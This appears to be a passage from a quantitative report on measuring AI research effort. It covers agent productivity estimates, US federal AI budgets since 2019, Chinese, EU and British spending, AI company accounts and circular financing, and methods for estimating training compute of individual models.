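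Self-reported productivity is an even weaker basis for a count. In an 11-week review of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. But the company's models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different methods.

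If both main figures were right, a 12-fold increase in labor would have raised the pace of progress by a factor of 12^0.26. The exponent, 0.26, is close to the low published estimates of λ, but it would also reflect any shortage of compute for experiments. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered the staff estimates very weak evidence. Outsiders can't check this much further, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on most.

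#### Counting agents as spending

The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at the prices outside customers pay. At a skilled wage of $100,000 a year, or $400 per working day, that much AI would count as six standard researchers. The median understates total use because a tenth of the researchers used at least $23,000 a day, which means the average was at least $3,300.

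Dollar figures also need a correction for falling prices. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures growth in what the agents would cost at list prices. A price index in ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* fell from over $2 per million tokens (the pieces of text that models process) in June to 99 cents in early September. If OpenAI's prices fell as fast, the same daily spending would have bought twice as much text by September. How much research it bought would also depend on which models produced the text.

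#### Counting agents as compute

The number of agents that could run at once also follows from the available computing power. *Counting AGIs* uses the formula:

number of AI workers = available compute ÷ compute needed to run one worker

The second quantity is harder to estimate. A common guess is that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, which would make one H100 running at its full rated speed equal to one person. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* found that this conversion gives about 100,000 workers, roughly 500 times fewer than its own estimate. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports another Epoch AI estimate, with an upper bound of nearly 2 billion agents worldwide if they run on cheap models. These estimates cover capacity for all kinds of work, only a small part of which goes to AI research.

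#### What each count includes twice

| Agents counted as | Figure for OpenAI | What may count twice |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day (October) | Human help, and any output already credited to the researchers |
| Spending | $2,400 per day for the median researcher (October) | Chips and electricity already in the compute budget |
| Compute | about 100,000 workers, by the brain conversion | Operations already in the total for research compute |

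Adding agents to the headcount as extra researchers can count the same work twice. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks in the first half of 2026 needed at least one human intervention, and the headcount already includes the hours people spent on those interventions. If researchers are weighted by citations or results, their weights also already include whatever the agents contributed.

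The spending count includes the agents' cost twice, because OpenAI runs them on computing power that it already pays for. It also overstates that cost, because list prices include a profit margin that OpenAI does not pay to itself. Suppose a laboratory spends $50 million on researchers and $150 million on compute, including $30 million to run its agents. Its research spending is $200 million, and adding the agents' cost again would make it $230 million. An analyst who wants to count the agents as labor should move the $30 million from compute to labor, which leaves $120 million for training and experiments.

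## Government budgets since the 1990s

Few government budgets have a line for AI research. The US government has published regular AI totals only since 2019, so anyone who wants a figure for the 1990s or 2000s has to separate AI spending from that of larger programs.

### Finding AI in a budget

The simplest method is to add up the budget lines with AI in their titles, but this misses most of the spending. The US Army's line for AI and machine-learning basic research was $10.2 million in fiscal 2024, which ended in September 2024, according to HigherGov's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Basic Research*. The National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024) puts the Army's AI research that year at $114.6 million, eleven times as much. The line also had no money before 2022, so a series based on it would make it look as if the Army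 started AI research that year.

The federal program for Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) compiles broader, cross-agency tables of AI figures, divided into two parts. "Core AI" covers programs mainly about AI, and the "AI crosscut" covers the AI part of other programs, such as robotics or data management. Each agency has to judge how much of a program counts as AI. The tables also leave out classified programs, as Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* points out, and nobody outside government knows how large those are.

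Even for a single agency, AI funding totals can differ between sources. The National Science Foundation (NSF) reports $636 million in AI funding for 2024 and a request of $655 million for 2026. NITRD's tables list $825 million and $517 million for the same agency and years. AI funding would therefore rise by 3% according to NSF's figures but fall by 37% according to NITRD's.

Searching the text of grants and contracts can find AI projects inside any unclassified program, including programs from before agencies kept AI totals. But, as with papers, a keyword search misses some AI projects and picks up projects that mention AI only in passing. It also misses staff at government laboratories who work without a grant. Contract values can also overstate spending, since a five-year contract with a ceiling of $100 million may lead to orders worth only $10 million.

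Budget figures also refer to different stages of spending. Congress authorizes a program up to a funding limit, then separately decides how much to appropriate. The agency commits that money to grants and contracts and pays it out over several years. In its review of federal AI funding, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, found that the Energy Department's main program for advanced computing research had received less than a 2022 law authorized (SCSP 2024). Even the "actual" figures in NITRD's tables show budget authority, the amount agencies were allowed to commit, rather than the amount they paid out.

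### The US series

NITRD grew out of a 1991 law that requires a yearly report to Congress, but it first included AI in its report for fiscal 2020. Even the NSF, the natural source for the 1990s, had no separate AI line in its 2011 budget. MIRI's 2014 study estimated the NSF's AI funding at about $82 million in 2026 dollars by assuming AI's share of a larger division's budget. All civilian agencies spent about $98 million on basic AI research in 1988, and the NSF alone had about $305 million for core AI in 2019. These figures cover different things, so they cannot show whether civilian funding rose or fell in the 1990s.

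A usable series starts in 2019. The table combines core AI and the crosscut, and includes supplementary funds where the sources list them.

| Fiscal year | Non-defense ($ million) | DARPA ($ million) | Rest of Defense Department ($ million) | Total ($ million) | Non-defense in 2026 dollars ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, actual | 1,115 | not published | not published | – | 1,450 |
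| 2020, enacted | 1,127 | not published | not published | – | 1,440 |
| 2021, enacted | about 1,500 | not published | not published | – | 1,860 |
| 2022, requested | about 1,700 | not published | not published | – | 1,950 |
| 2023, actual | 2,546 | 335 | 326 | 3,207 | 2,780 |
| 2024, actual | 3,106 | 322 | 483 | 3,911 | 3,290 |
| 2025, estimated | 3,337 | 324 | 531 | 4,191 | 3,440 |
| 2026, requested | 2,187 | 242 | 394 | 2,823 | 2,190 |

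The figures for 2019 and 2020 come from the National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY2021 Budget* (2020), and those for 2021 and 2022 from FedScoop. The 2023 row comes from the 2024 edition of the council's supplement, and the last three rows from the latest edition, *Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request* (May 2026). NITRD classes the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency as non-defense.

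The Defense Department (called the Department of War in the latest NITRD Budget Supplement) did not release its AI research figures for the early years. It began reporting them in the fiscal 2023 edition, according to GovWin's *AI R&D in the FY 2023 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2022). A total that includes defense therefore jumps at that point even if spending did not change.

Other figures for those years are higher than the later ones. Federal News Network's *Trump budget projects doubling federal AI research spending by FY 2022* puts the Defense Department's AI budget at $780 million for 2020. A senior official put it at nearly $1 billion in a 2019 speech, according to Federal Budget IQ (2019). The White House put DARPA's AI research alone at $459 million for 2021. But NITRD's figure for the whole department in 2023 is only $661 million, of which DARPA had $335 million. The earlier figures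 probably include more than research; the official's, for example, covered the Joint AI Center, which helped the armed forces use AI. Combining the earlier and later figures in one series would therefore show a cut that may not have happened.

The 2026 request is a third lower than the 2025 estimate, but Congress did not follow it. Congress gave the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, about $47.5 billion instead of the requested $27 billion to $30 billion, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. Under the request, NIH's spending on AI research would have fallen from $1,265 million to $748 million. If NIH kept that spending at the 2025 level and every other agency got only what the request proposed, the total would be about $3.3 billion.

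The requests for 2027 include much larger sums for computing. The Energy Department requested $1.2 billion for AI, including money for seven supercomputers, according to Government Executive (2026). The Defense Department requested $4.2 billion for its own AI infrastructure, about as much as all the AI research in NITRD's 2025 total. All of the Defense Department money would have to come from a special bill outside the regular yearly budget, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*. Much of it would probably be capital expenditure, so it shouldn't be added to the research series.

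### The 2021 target

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence proposed doubling non-defense AI research funding every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. In *Accelerating AI Innovation*, the commission argued that commercial goals had narrowed the field and that the increase would bring AI funding close to federal spending on biomedical research. Its *Funding Recommendation Table* lists the yearly amounts.

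| Fiscal year | Target ($ billion) | Non-defense AI research ($ billion) | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2 | 1.7 (requested) | 85% |
| 2023 | 4 | 2.5 | 64% |
| 2024 | 8 | 3.1 | 39% |
| 2025 | 16 | 3.3 (estimated) | 21% |
| 2026 | 32 | 2.2 (requested) | 7% |

Over the five years, the target totals $62 billion, while the budget figures total about $13 billion. Using the 2025 estimate for 2026 as well would raise the budget total to only $14 billion. Funding grew quickly up to 2024, but the target grew much faster.

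The commission's starting figure for non-defense spending in 2020 was slightly too low. It was just under $1 billion, which matches the $973.5 million the president had requested, but Congress enacted $1,118 million. SCSP later compared the $32 billion target with current spending of roughly $3 billion, but the spending figure included defense research and the target did not, so the actual gap was wider. The commission wanted a separate $8 billion a year for defense AI research. The Defense Department's unclassified total for 2025 was about a tenth of that.

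### China, the European Union and Britain

China does not publish its total spending on AI research. In 2019, Acharya and Arnold of CSET used public research budgets and grant records to provisionally estimate that the state spent between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion on AI research in 2018, including defense. Where the records did not give an AI share, they assumed one. The range was wide, but it ruled out popular claims at the time that China was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI research. If spending has since grown by 10% a year, which is only a guess, it would be between $4 billion and $18 billion in 2026.

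Those larger claims often rest on government guidance funds, which buy shares in companies. A 2021 CSET study counted 1,741 such funds across all industries, with a combined target of 11 trillion yuan. They had raised 4.76 trillion yuan, or 43% of the target. Funds have spent less than they have raised, because they invest over many years and may not find enough suitable companies. A national fund can also put money into a provincial fund, which then puts it into a city fund, so adding up all three would count the same money three times.

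Guidance funds also differ from research grants in purpose. A company can use the investment to build a factory or pay salespeople, and the state can later sell its shares. Private investors and state-owned companies also contribute to the funds. In March 2025, Chinese officials announced a venture fund for AI and other new technologies that was meant to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan over 20 years. Spread evenly, this is about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) a year for all the technologies, much of it from local governments and private investors.

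The European Commission puts its own AI funding at about €1 billion a year, from the EU's research and digital programs for 2021 to 2027. This is a planned amount and excludes member states' research budgets, so it is a minimum for public AI funding in the EU. The Commission's best-known figure is larger. In February 2025 it said it would mobilize €200 billion for AI, but companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of that, and not all of the rest was new money for research.

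The British government's 2021 AI strategy counted more than £2.3 billion of public AI funding since 2014, or about £330 million a year. It added up separate initiatives, a method that can miss AI research paid for from universities' general grants. The 2025 spending review set aside £2 billion for the government's AI plan, including money for computers, or about £500 million a year if spread over four years. British announcements have exceeded spending. In 2024 a new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects because its predecessor had announced them without providing the money.

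These estimates differ too much in scope to rank the four governments precisely. China's covers research and defense, the EU's covers only one level of government, and Britain's combines research with equipment.

### One program counted three ways

NIH's program for managing and analyzing large collections of data shows how much a total for AI spending can depend on classification. The program, which funds databases and medical image analysis among other things, had $1,328 million in 2024, and NIH counted $535 million of that (40%) as AI. Under other definitions, the AI portion could range from zero, if only programs with AI as their main purpose count, to the full amount, if all large-scale data analysis does.

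| How the program counts | Amount counted as AI ($ million) | Federal AI total for 2024 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Not AI | 0 | 3,376 |
| Partly AI | 535 | 3,911 |
| Fully AI | 1,328 | 4,705 |

This decision changes the federal total by up to 39%. It can also change the growth rate, because agencies revise their shares. The 2024 edition of the budget tables lists only $400 million of the same program, or 30%, as AI for the same year. The program's budget was almost the same in both editions.

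The federal AI total for 2024 rose from $3,013 million in the 2024 edition to $3,911 million in the 2026 edition. Some of the increase may be real, since the first figure was for enacted budgets, and agencies often fund more work in priority areas than they planned. But NIH's total computing research budget rose by only 3% between the editions, while the part counted as AI rose by 20%. Federal AI funding fell by 6% from 2023 to 2024 according to the older edition, but rose by 22% with the newer figure for 2024.

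### Real growth

Non-defense AI research funding grew 2.8-fold from 2019 to 2024, or by about 18% a year after inflation. More than half of the increase came from NIH, which counted 12% of its computing research as AI in 2019 and 43% in 2024. Some of that change must be real, because medical researchers took up deep learning in those years, but some is probably relabeling. Without NIH, funding grew by about 10% a year after inflation.

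Growth since the 1980s has been much slower. In 2026 dollars, total federal AI funding rose from about $765 million in 1988 to about $4.1 billion in 2024, or $2.4 billion for core AI alone, which is real growth of 3% to 5% a year. This rate is approximate because, according to NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard*, NITRD's AI figures are strictly comparable only with each other. Growth from the mid-1990s would probably be faster, since 1988 was near the peak of the Strategic Computing program, but there is no federal AI total for the mid-1990s.

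## Company accounts and investment totals

Companies now spend far more on AI than governments do, but few publish a figure for AI research alone. Press reports use "AI funding" for at least four different sums:

- Money raised is what investors and lenders pay into a company, which may keep it in the bank for years.
- R&D expense is what a company spends on research and development in a given year, including salaries and rented computing.
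- Capital expenditure pays for data centers, chips and other lasting assets.
- The cost of running models for users is mostly inference, and companies usually report it as part of their cost of revenue.

Of the expenses in a company's accounts, only R&D measures research, and it also includes much product engineering that would fail the OECD's test. OpenAI's audited accounts show costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. R&D made up $19.18 billion of that, cost of revenue $7.5 billion, sales and marketing $5.73 billion, and administration $1.57 billion. R&D expense grew about 2.5-fold from $7.81 billion in 2024.

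Net losses get the most striking headlines but are the least useful figures. OpenAI's net loss for 2025, $38.5 billion, was larger than all its costs because the accounts included a $41.55 billion charge for changes in the value of investors' claims on the company. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that came from a similar charge, mainly because the company had become more valuable. Its operating loss, which leaves out such charges, was $693 million.

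### The AI Index investment series

Stanford HAI's AI Index publishes the best-known total for AI investment. In its series, corporate investment rose to about $361 billion in 2021, fell to $201 billion in 2023 and recovered to $252 billion in 2024. In 2025, the latest year, it more than doubled to about $580 billion. Private investment, the part that goes to companies not listed on a stock exchange, was $104 billion in 2023, $151 billion in 2024 and about $345 billion in 2025.

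The corporate total also includes acquisitions, minority stakes and public share offerings. The money spent on an acquisition goes to the company's previous owners and does not necessarily increase its research budget. The largest acquisition in the 2022 figures was Microsoft's $19.8 billion purchase of Nuance, a speech recognition company that did a lot of AI research.

Many of the companies in the series use AI without doing much research on it. One of the largest acquisitions of 2022 was the purchase of Citrix, which mainly sold software for remote work, for about $17 billion. The largest private investment that year was $2.5 billion for GAC Aion, a Chinese maker of electric cars. Car makers do some AI research, but most of that money presumably paid for factories, batteries and sales.

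Like the AI Index's paper counts, the totals change between editions as the data supplier finds more deals and reclassifies companies. The 2023 edition put corporate investment in 2021 at about $276 billion, and the 2025 edition put it at $361 billion, 31% more.

The series can move in the opposite direction to research. It fell by 44% between 2021 and 2023, while the developers of large language models were expanding quickly. Higher interest rates and lower share prices had made acquisitions and new listings less attractive, which strongly affects this series but has much less effect on the number of experiments a laboratory runs.

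### Money raised by AI developers

Epoch AI's data avoid some of these problems because they cover only a few companies whose main business includes building their own models. By September 2025, Epoch AI had found nearly $100 billion of debt and equity raised by such companies (*Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub*, 2025). When employees or early investors sell their shares to someone else, the company gets nothing, so *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) records the new funding from such a sale as zero.

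New funding can arrive long after it is announced. When OpenAI announced a $40 billion investment in March 2025, $10 billion was due at once and the other $30 billion by the end of the year. A company also does not have to spend the money when it arrives. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Its operating expenses for 2025 alone were larger than the $9.4 billion difference, so revenue must have paid for most of what it had spent. The amount raised would therefore be a very inaccurate estimate of Anthropic's research spending, and it could be too high or too low.

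Anthropic planned to sell about 801 million new shares to the public at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17. At those prices, the sale would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before fees. Existing shareholders offered another 24 million shares, worth up to $1.8 billion, and Anthropic would receive none of that money.

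### Spending on compute

Computing power is the largest cost for most AI developers. Epoch AI collects figures on their yearly spending on it, which are mostly bills from cloud companies and exclude the cost of building data centers. The table combines its estimates with newer figures from company accounts.

| Year | OpenAI ($ billion) | Anthropic ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.4 (projected, includes data) | – |
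| 2023 | – | 0.4 |
| 2024 | 6.8 | 2.5 |
| 2025 | 16.3 | 6.8 (7.3 in its accounts) |
| 2026 | about 50 (committed) | 18.8 (first nine months) |

Epoch AI's estimates for 2025, made largely from press reports, can be checked against the accounts that came out later. Its estimate of Anthropic's compute was 7% too low. It put the company's total expenses at $9.7 billion, based on what Anthropic was telling investors near the end of the year, but the accounts show $12.65 billion. The press reports were therefore much more accurate on compute than on other expenses.

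The $16.3 billion estimate for OpenAI is harder to check. According to Zitron, OpenAI's accounts list $17.2 billion in payments to Microsoft in 2025, but some of that may have been for services other than computing, and OpenAI also rents computing from other companies. The true figure was probably somewhat higher than the estimate.

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months of 2026 were $14.4 billion, or 329%, higher than a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. That implies expenses of $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025 and $18.8 billion in 2026. Subtracting the $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026 leaves about $9.8 billion for the third quarter, which agrees with the "nearly $10 billion" in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's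 threefold.

The amount of computing has not grown at quite the same rate as spending. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic bought much of its extra capacity that quarter on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. Its operating expenses of $17.5 billion for the quarter also included $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' donations to charity, which readers might mistake for part of the cost of building AI.

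Commitments for future years are much larger than current spending. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, which would take 23 years at its third-quarter rate. Most of the contracts run for five to ten years, so the company must expect to spend far more per year, but some of the spending is uncertain. Tom's Hardware reports that either side can cancel the SpaceXAI contract, worth up to $120.5 billion, at 90 days' notice once its initial periods end in early 2027. Epoch AI's figure of $50 billion for OpenAI in 2026 is also a commitment, and actual spending may differ.

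### Research, training and serving users

A developer uses the same chips to train models, run experiments and answer users' questions, so its total compute is a poor measure of research unless it is broken down by use. A few sets of accounts make this breakdown possible.

| Company | Period | Research and training ($ million) | Serving users ($ million) | Research and training as share of compute |
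|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (payments to Microsoft) | 2025 | 10,590 | 6,047 | 62% |
| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | at least 1,200 | 1,020 to 1,140 | at least 52% |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | at least 5,930 | 2,380 to 3,020 | at least 66% |
| MiniMax | First nine months of 2025 | 142 | 38 | 79% |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | 183 | 9 | 95% |

The higher figures for Anthropic's serving costs include the cost of free access to Claude. Epoch AI took the figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, from documents that the companies published before listing their shares in January 2026. MiniMax had revenue of only $53 million and Z.ai only $27 million in the periods shown, so they had few paying users to serve.

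The larger companies spend between half and two-thirds of their compute budgets on research and training. Anthropic's share for research and training rose between 2025 and 2026, even though its revenue grew 14-fold. One possible reason is that the cost of serving each customer fell. Another is that Anthropic had too few chips to meet demand, which would have limited its spending on serving customers.

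These shares depend on accounting choices that outsiders cannot check. Anthropic runs all its work on a shared pool of chips and does not disclose how it divides the cost. Its research share also includes the company's internal use of Claude, even for work that isn't research, such as writing a sales presentation. Zitron infers from OpenAI's accounts that its R&D payments to Microsoft were mostly for training models.

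Separating research from training is harder still. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that about $5 billion of the roughly $7 billion OpenAI spent in 2024 went to R&D compute. Only a minority of that $5 billion paid for the final training runs of released models, and the rest went to experiments, failed runs and unreleased models. Training a well-known model therefore costs much less than the research behind it, even before salaries.

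### Capital expenditure of the cloud companies

The largest numbers in the news are for capital expenditure. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their yearly totals have nearly quintupled since 2023.

| Year | Capital expenditure of the four companies ($ billion) |
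|---|---|
| 2023 | about 150 |
| 2024 | about 250 |
| 2025 | about 410 |
| 2026 | 720 to 740 (company forecasts) |

The totals for 2023 and 2025 are sums of the companies' quarterly results, and the other two are derived from Fitzgerald's figures. For 2026, Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Google $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion. With a fifth company, the total could reach $828 billion, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

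Very little of this is an AI research budget. Amazon's figure includes warehouses and delivery vehicles. All four companies buy servers for ordinary websites, email and video as well as for AI. Many of the servers that run AI answer users' questions or rank advertisements. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to the leading developers of AI models, and those developers use only part of their share for research.

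When companies are growing fast, their annual capital expenditure also far exceeds the value of the computing they use that year. If a company buys servers for $12 billion and uses them for six years, its accounts spread the cost as depreciation of $2 billion a year, which is closer to that value. According to Epoch AI, a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate, so nearly all of the money appears in the accounts before any model is trained there.

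Capital expenditure can also miss AI spending, because other companies now buy chips for AI developers. Hindustan Times describes one arrangement in which a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic. The first such deal raised $35 billion and a later one $63 billion. Neither sum counts as money that Anthropic raised, and neither has to appear in the accounts of the four cloud companies. Developers use such deals because their plans cost more than their profits and perhaps more than they could raise themselves, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

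### Following $10 billion through the totals

The four kinds of "AI funding" overlap because the same money passes from one company to the next. Suppose an investor puts $10 billion into an AI developer, which spends all of it on renting computing power from a cloud company. The developer uses 60% of the computing power for research and training, and the rest to serve users. The cloud company spends $8 billion on a data center to supply the capacity, and $5 billion of that goes to a chip maker. The amounts are invented, but each step is common.

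| What happens | Published total | Amount ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| The investor buys shares in the developer | Private AI investment | 10 |
| The developer rents computing power | Developers' compute spending | 10 |
| The cloud company bills the developer | Cloud revenue from AI | 10 |
| The cloud company builds a data center | Capital expenditure | 8 |
| The chip maker sells chips | AI chip sales | 5 |

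Adding up the five totals would give $43 billion from an investment of $10 billion, of which $6 billion paid for research. To avoid counting the same money more than once, an analyst has to choose one point in the chain. For research, the best choice is the developer's R&D expense, because that is the first point where anyone knows what the computing is for.

The totals inflate further when money returns to the developer. If the chip maker in the example invests $2 billion of its profits in the same developer, private investment rises to $12 billion, though only $10 billion came from outside. The developer can then rent more computing, which repeats the cycle.

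Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, and Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and $114.5 billion with Google. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude through their cloud marketplaces, which brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Each cloud company keeps a fee from these sales, which Anthropic counts as an expense. The fee therefore appears in Anthropic's revenue, in its costs and in the cloud company's revenue.

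The $41 billion from Amazon and Google would cover only 18% of what Anthropic has promised to pay them, so these deals are far from fully circular, although critics call them circular. Most of the rest will have to come from customers and other investors. Customers' payments are new money, even when they come through Amazon.

The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" in its Financial Stability Report of late November 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The Bank was concerned that trouble at one company could spread more easily to the others. The same features make the money hard to count. For example, the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and much of that money presumably pays for data centers, so adding it to their capital expenditure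 would count it twice.

Circular deals distort the totals for investment and revenue more than those for R&D. If the same dollar circulates twice and pays for experiments each time, it has paid for two dollars' worth of experiments, and R&D expense should count both. It should not include the investment that funded the experiments or the cost of the chips they ran on, since the developer's rent already covers the chips.

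### Company research before 2010

For most of the field's history, no company published a figure for AI research, and Epoch AI's data on AI companies start only in the 2010s. US accounting rules have required companies to report their total R&D expense since the mid-1970s, but not to break it down by subject. IBM's annual report for 1985 shows what the company spent on research and development, but not how much of that went to speech recognition or expert systems rather than disk drives.

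These totals at least help set limits on AI spending. In 2010 IBM reported about $6.0 billion of R&D, Microsoft $8.7 billion and Google $3.8 billion, a total of $18.5 billion. If between 1% and 10% of that was AI research, they spent between $0.2 billion and $1.9 billion on it, or roughly $0.3 billion to $2.8 billion in 2026 dollars. The upper limit is generous, since AI and related fields made up between 10% and 20% of computer science papers at the time, and most company R&D is product development. The lower limit may be too low for Google, which by then used machine learning in search ranking, translation and advertising.

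Even this method fails before the 1990s, because much of the relevant work took place at companies such as AT&T, whose researchers classified it as telephone engineering. Scattered figures, such as the rough guess of $70 million a year for companies selling expert systems, are not enough to build a time series or calculate a growth rate.

### Private research spending in 2025 and 2026

No published total covers private AI research today either, but accounts for the two leading independent developers narrow the range of possible totals. In 2025, OpenAI's R&D expense was $19.2 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute that year, or $7 billion including the cost of all its staff. Together the two companies spent between $23 billion and $26 billion on R&D.

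The other large developers report R&D only for the whole company. Google DeepMind may have had nearly as much computing power as OpenAI at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, though the estimate is very uncertain. Meta and SpaceXAI also had a great deal. Chinese companies, makers of self-driving cars and thousands of smaller firms also do AI research. If all of these together spent between half and twice as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, private AI research would have cost between $35 billion and $80 billion in 2025.

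A similar calculation for 2026 relies on estimates for both companies. If Anthropic spends as much on compute in the fourth quarter as in the third, its compute spending for the year will be about $29 billion. Two-thirds of that is $19 billion, and adding staff costs would bring its research spending to between $20 billion and $25 billion. If OpenAI spends $50 billion on compute and uses 62% of it for research and training, the same share as in its payments to Microsoft, it will spend $31 billion on research compute. Its R&D expense in 2025 was 1.8 times the R&D part of those payments, because it also covers salaries and other suppliers, so the total for 2026 could be as high as $56 billion.

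The two companies together would then spend between $51 billion and $81 billion in 2026, and all companies between roughly $75 billion and $240 billion. The $240 billion upper end is less than a third of the capital expenditure of the five largest spenders. The range for all companies is wide mainly because some, above all Google and Meta, do not separate AI from the rest of their research, so better data on OpenAI or Anthropic would narrow it only slightly. All these figures use the accounting definition of R&D, and the OECD's stricter definition would lower them by an unknown amount.

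## Compute records of individual AI systems since the 1950s

Analysts can often estimate how much computing an individual AI system used, because a paper on a learning program usually describes the program and its data, or the machine it ran on. Budgets and company accounts do not show how much computing the AI field used in its early decades, but estimates of training compute for individual systems go back to the early 1950s, further than any other record of the field's computing.

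### Two ways to estimate training compute

One method counts the operations that training requires. A neural network consists of connections, each with an adjustable number called a parameter. When a language model processes one token of text, it does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working back through the network to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, so the total is six:

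training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the model goes through the same text twice, each token counts twice. For models that use only part of their network for each token, only the parameters in use count.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × rated speed × share of rated speed achieved × time

Chips fall short of their rated speed because they often wait for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30% to 50% of rated speed as typical for large training runs. The share for an individual model is usually a guess, since *Records* lists a measured or calculated value for fewer than 100 of the 3,731 models in Epoch AI's database.

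Llama 2-70B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, is documented well enough for both methods. It has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

Meta also reported 1,720,320 hours of computing on Nvidia A100 chips, which have a rated speed of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second. If they achieved 40% of that speed:

1,720,320 hours × 3,600 seconds × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.40 = 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP

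The operation count is 9% higher. The two figures would match if the chips had achieved 43% of their rated speed, which is well within the usual range.

Estimates for older systems agree nearly as well. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) used both methods on AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network trained for five to six days on two graphics cards. Both gave about 5 × 10^17 FLOP and differed by 7%. The largest gap in OpenAI's published examples was about 40%, for a 2016 project that trained 12,800 small networks to search for a good design.

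Missing details can cause much larger errors. MedBERT's developers reported that they trained the medical language model for a week on one chip, but not which number format they used. According to Epoch AI, the number format alone could change the compute estimate by a factor of four. When a developer publishes almost nothing, Epoch AI may compare the model's test scores with those of models whose training compute is known. This method will overestimate the compute of a model that scores well because of better data or training techniques.

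Epoch AI labels its estimates by their likely error. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 30. Its estimate for GPT-4, 2 × 10^25 FLOP, relies on secondhand reports and is speculative, so the true figure could be anywhere from 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26.

### The 2018 and 2022 studies

OpenAI's 2018 study was the first widely known attempt to build a series from such estimates. It covered 15 well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time. Training compute doubled every 3.4 months and grew 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. OpenAI attributed most of this growth to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

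OpenAI later added ten older systems, starting with the perceptron, an early neural network that it dates to 1959. It aimed only to estimate their compute to the right order of magnitude. Until 2012, compute doubled about every two years, in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at about that rate.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 systems from 1952 to 2022. Each system had to learn from data, have experimental results, advance the state of the art and be notable, for example by having more than 1,000 citations. The researchers plotted compute on a logarithmic scale, where growth at a constant percentage rate forms a straight line, and fitted a line to each period. To find the error range, they repeated the calculation 1,000 times, each time resampling the data and multiplying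 each compute estimate by a random number between ½ and 2.

| Study | Period | Systems | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1959–2012 | 10 | about 2 years | 1.4-fold |
| OpenAI | 2012–2018 | 15 | 3.4 months | 11.5-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, before deep learning | 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months (17.0 to 29.3) | 1.5-fold |
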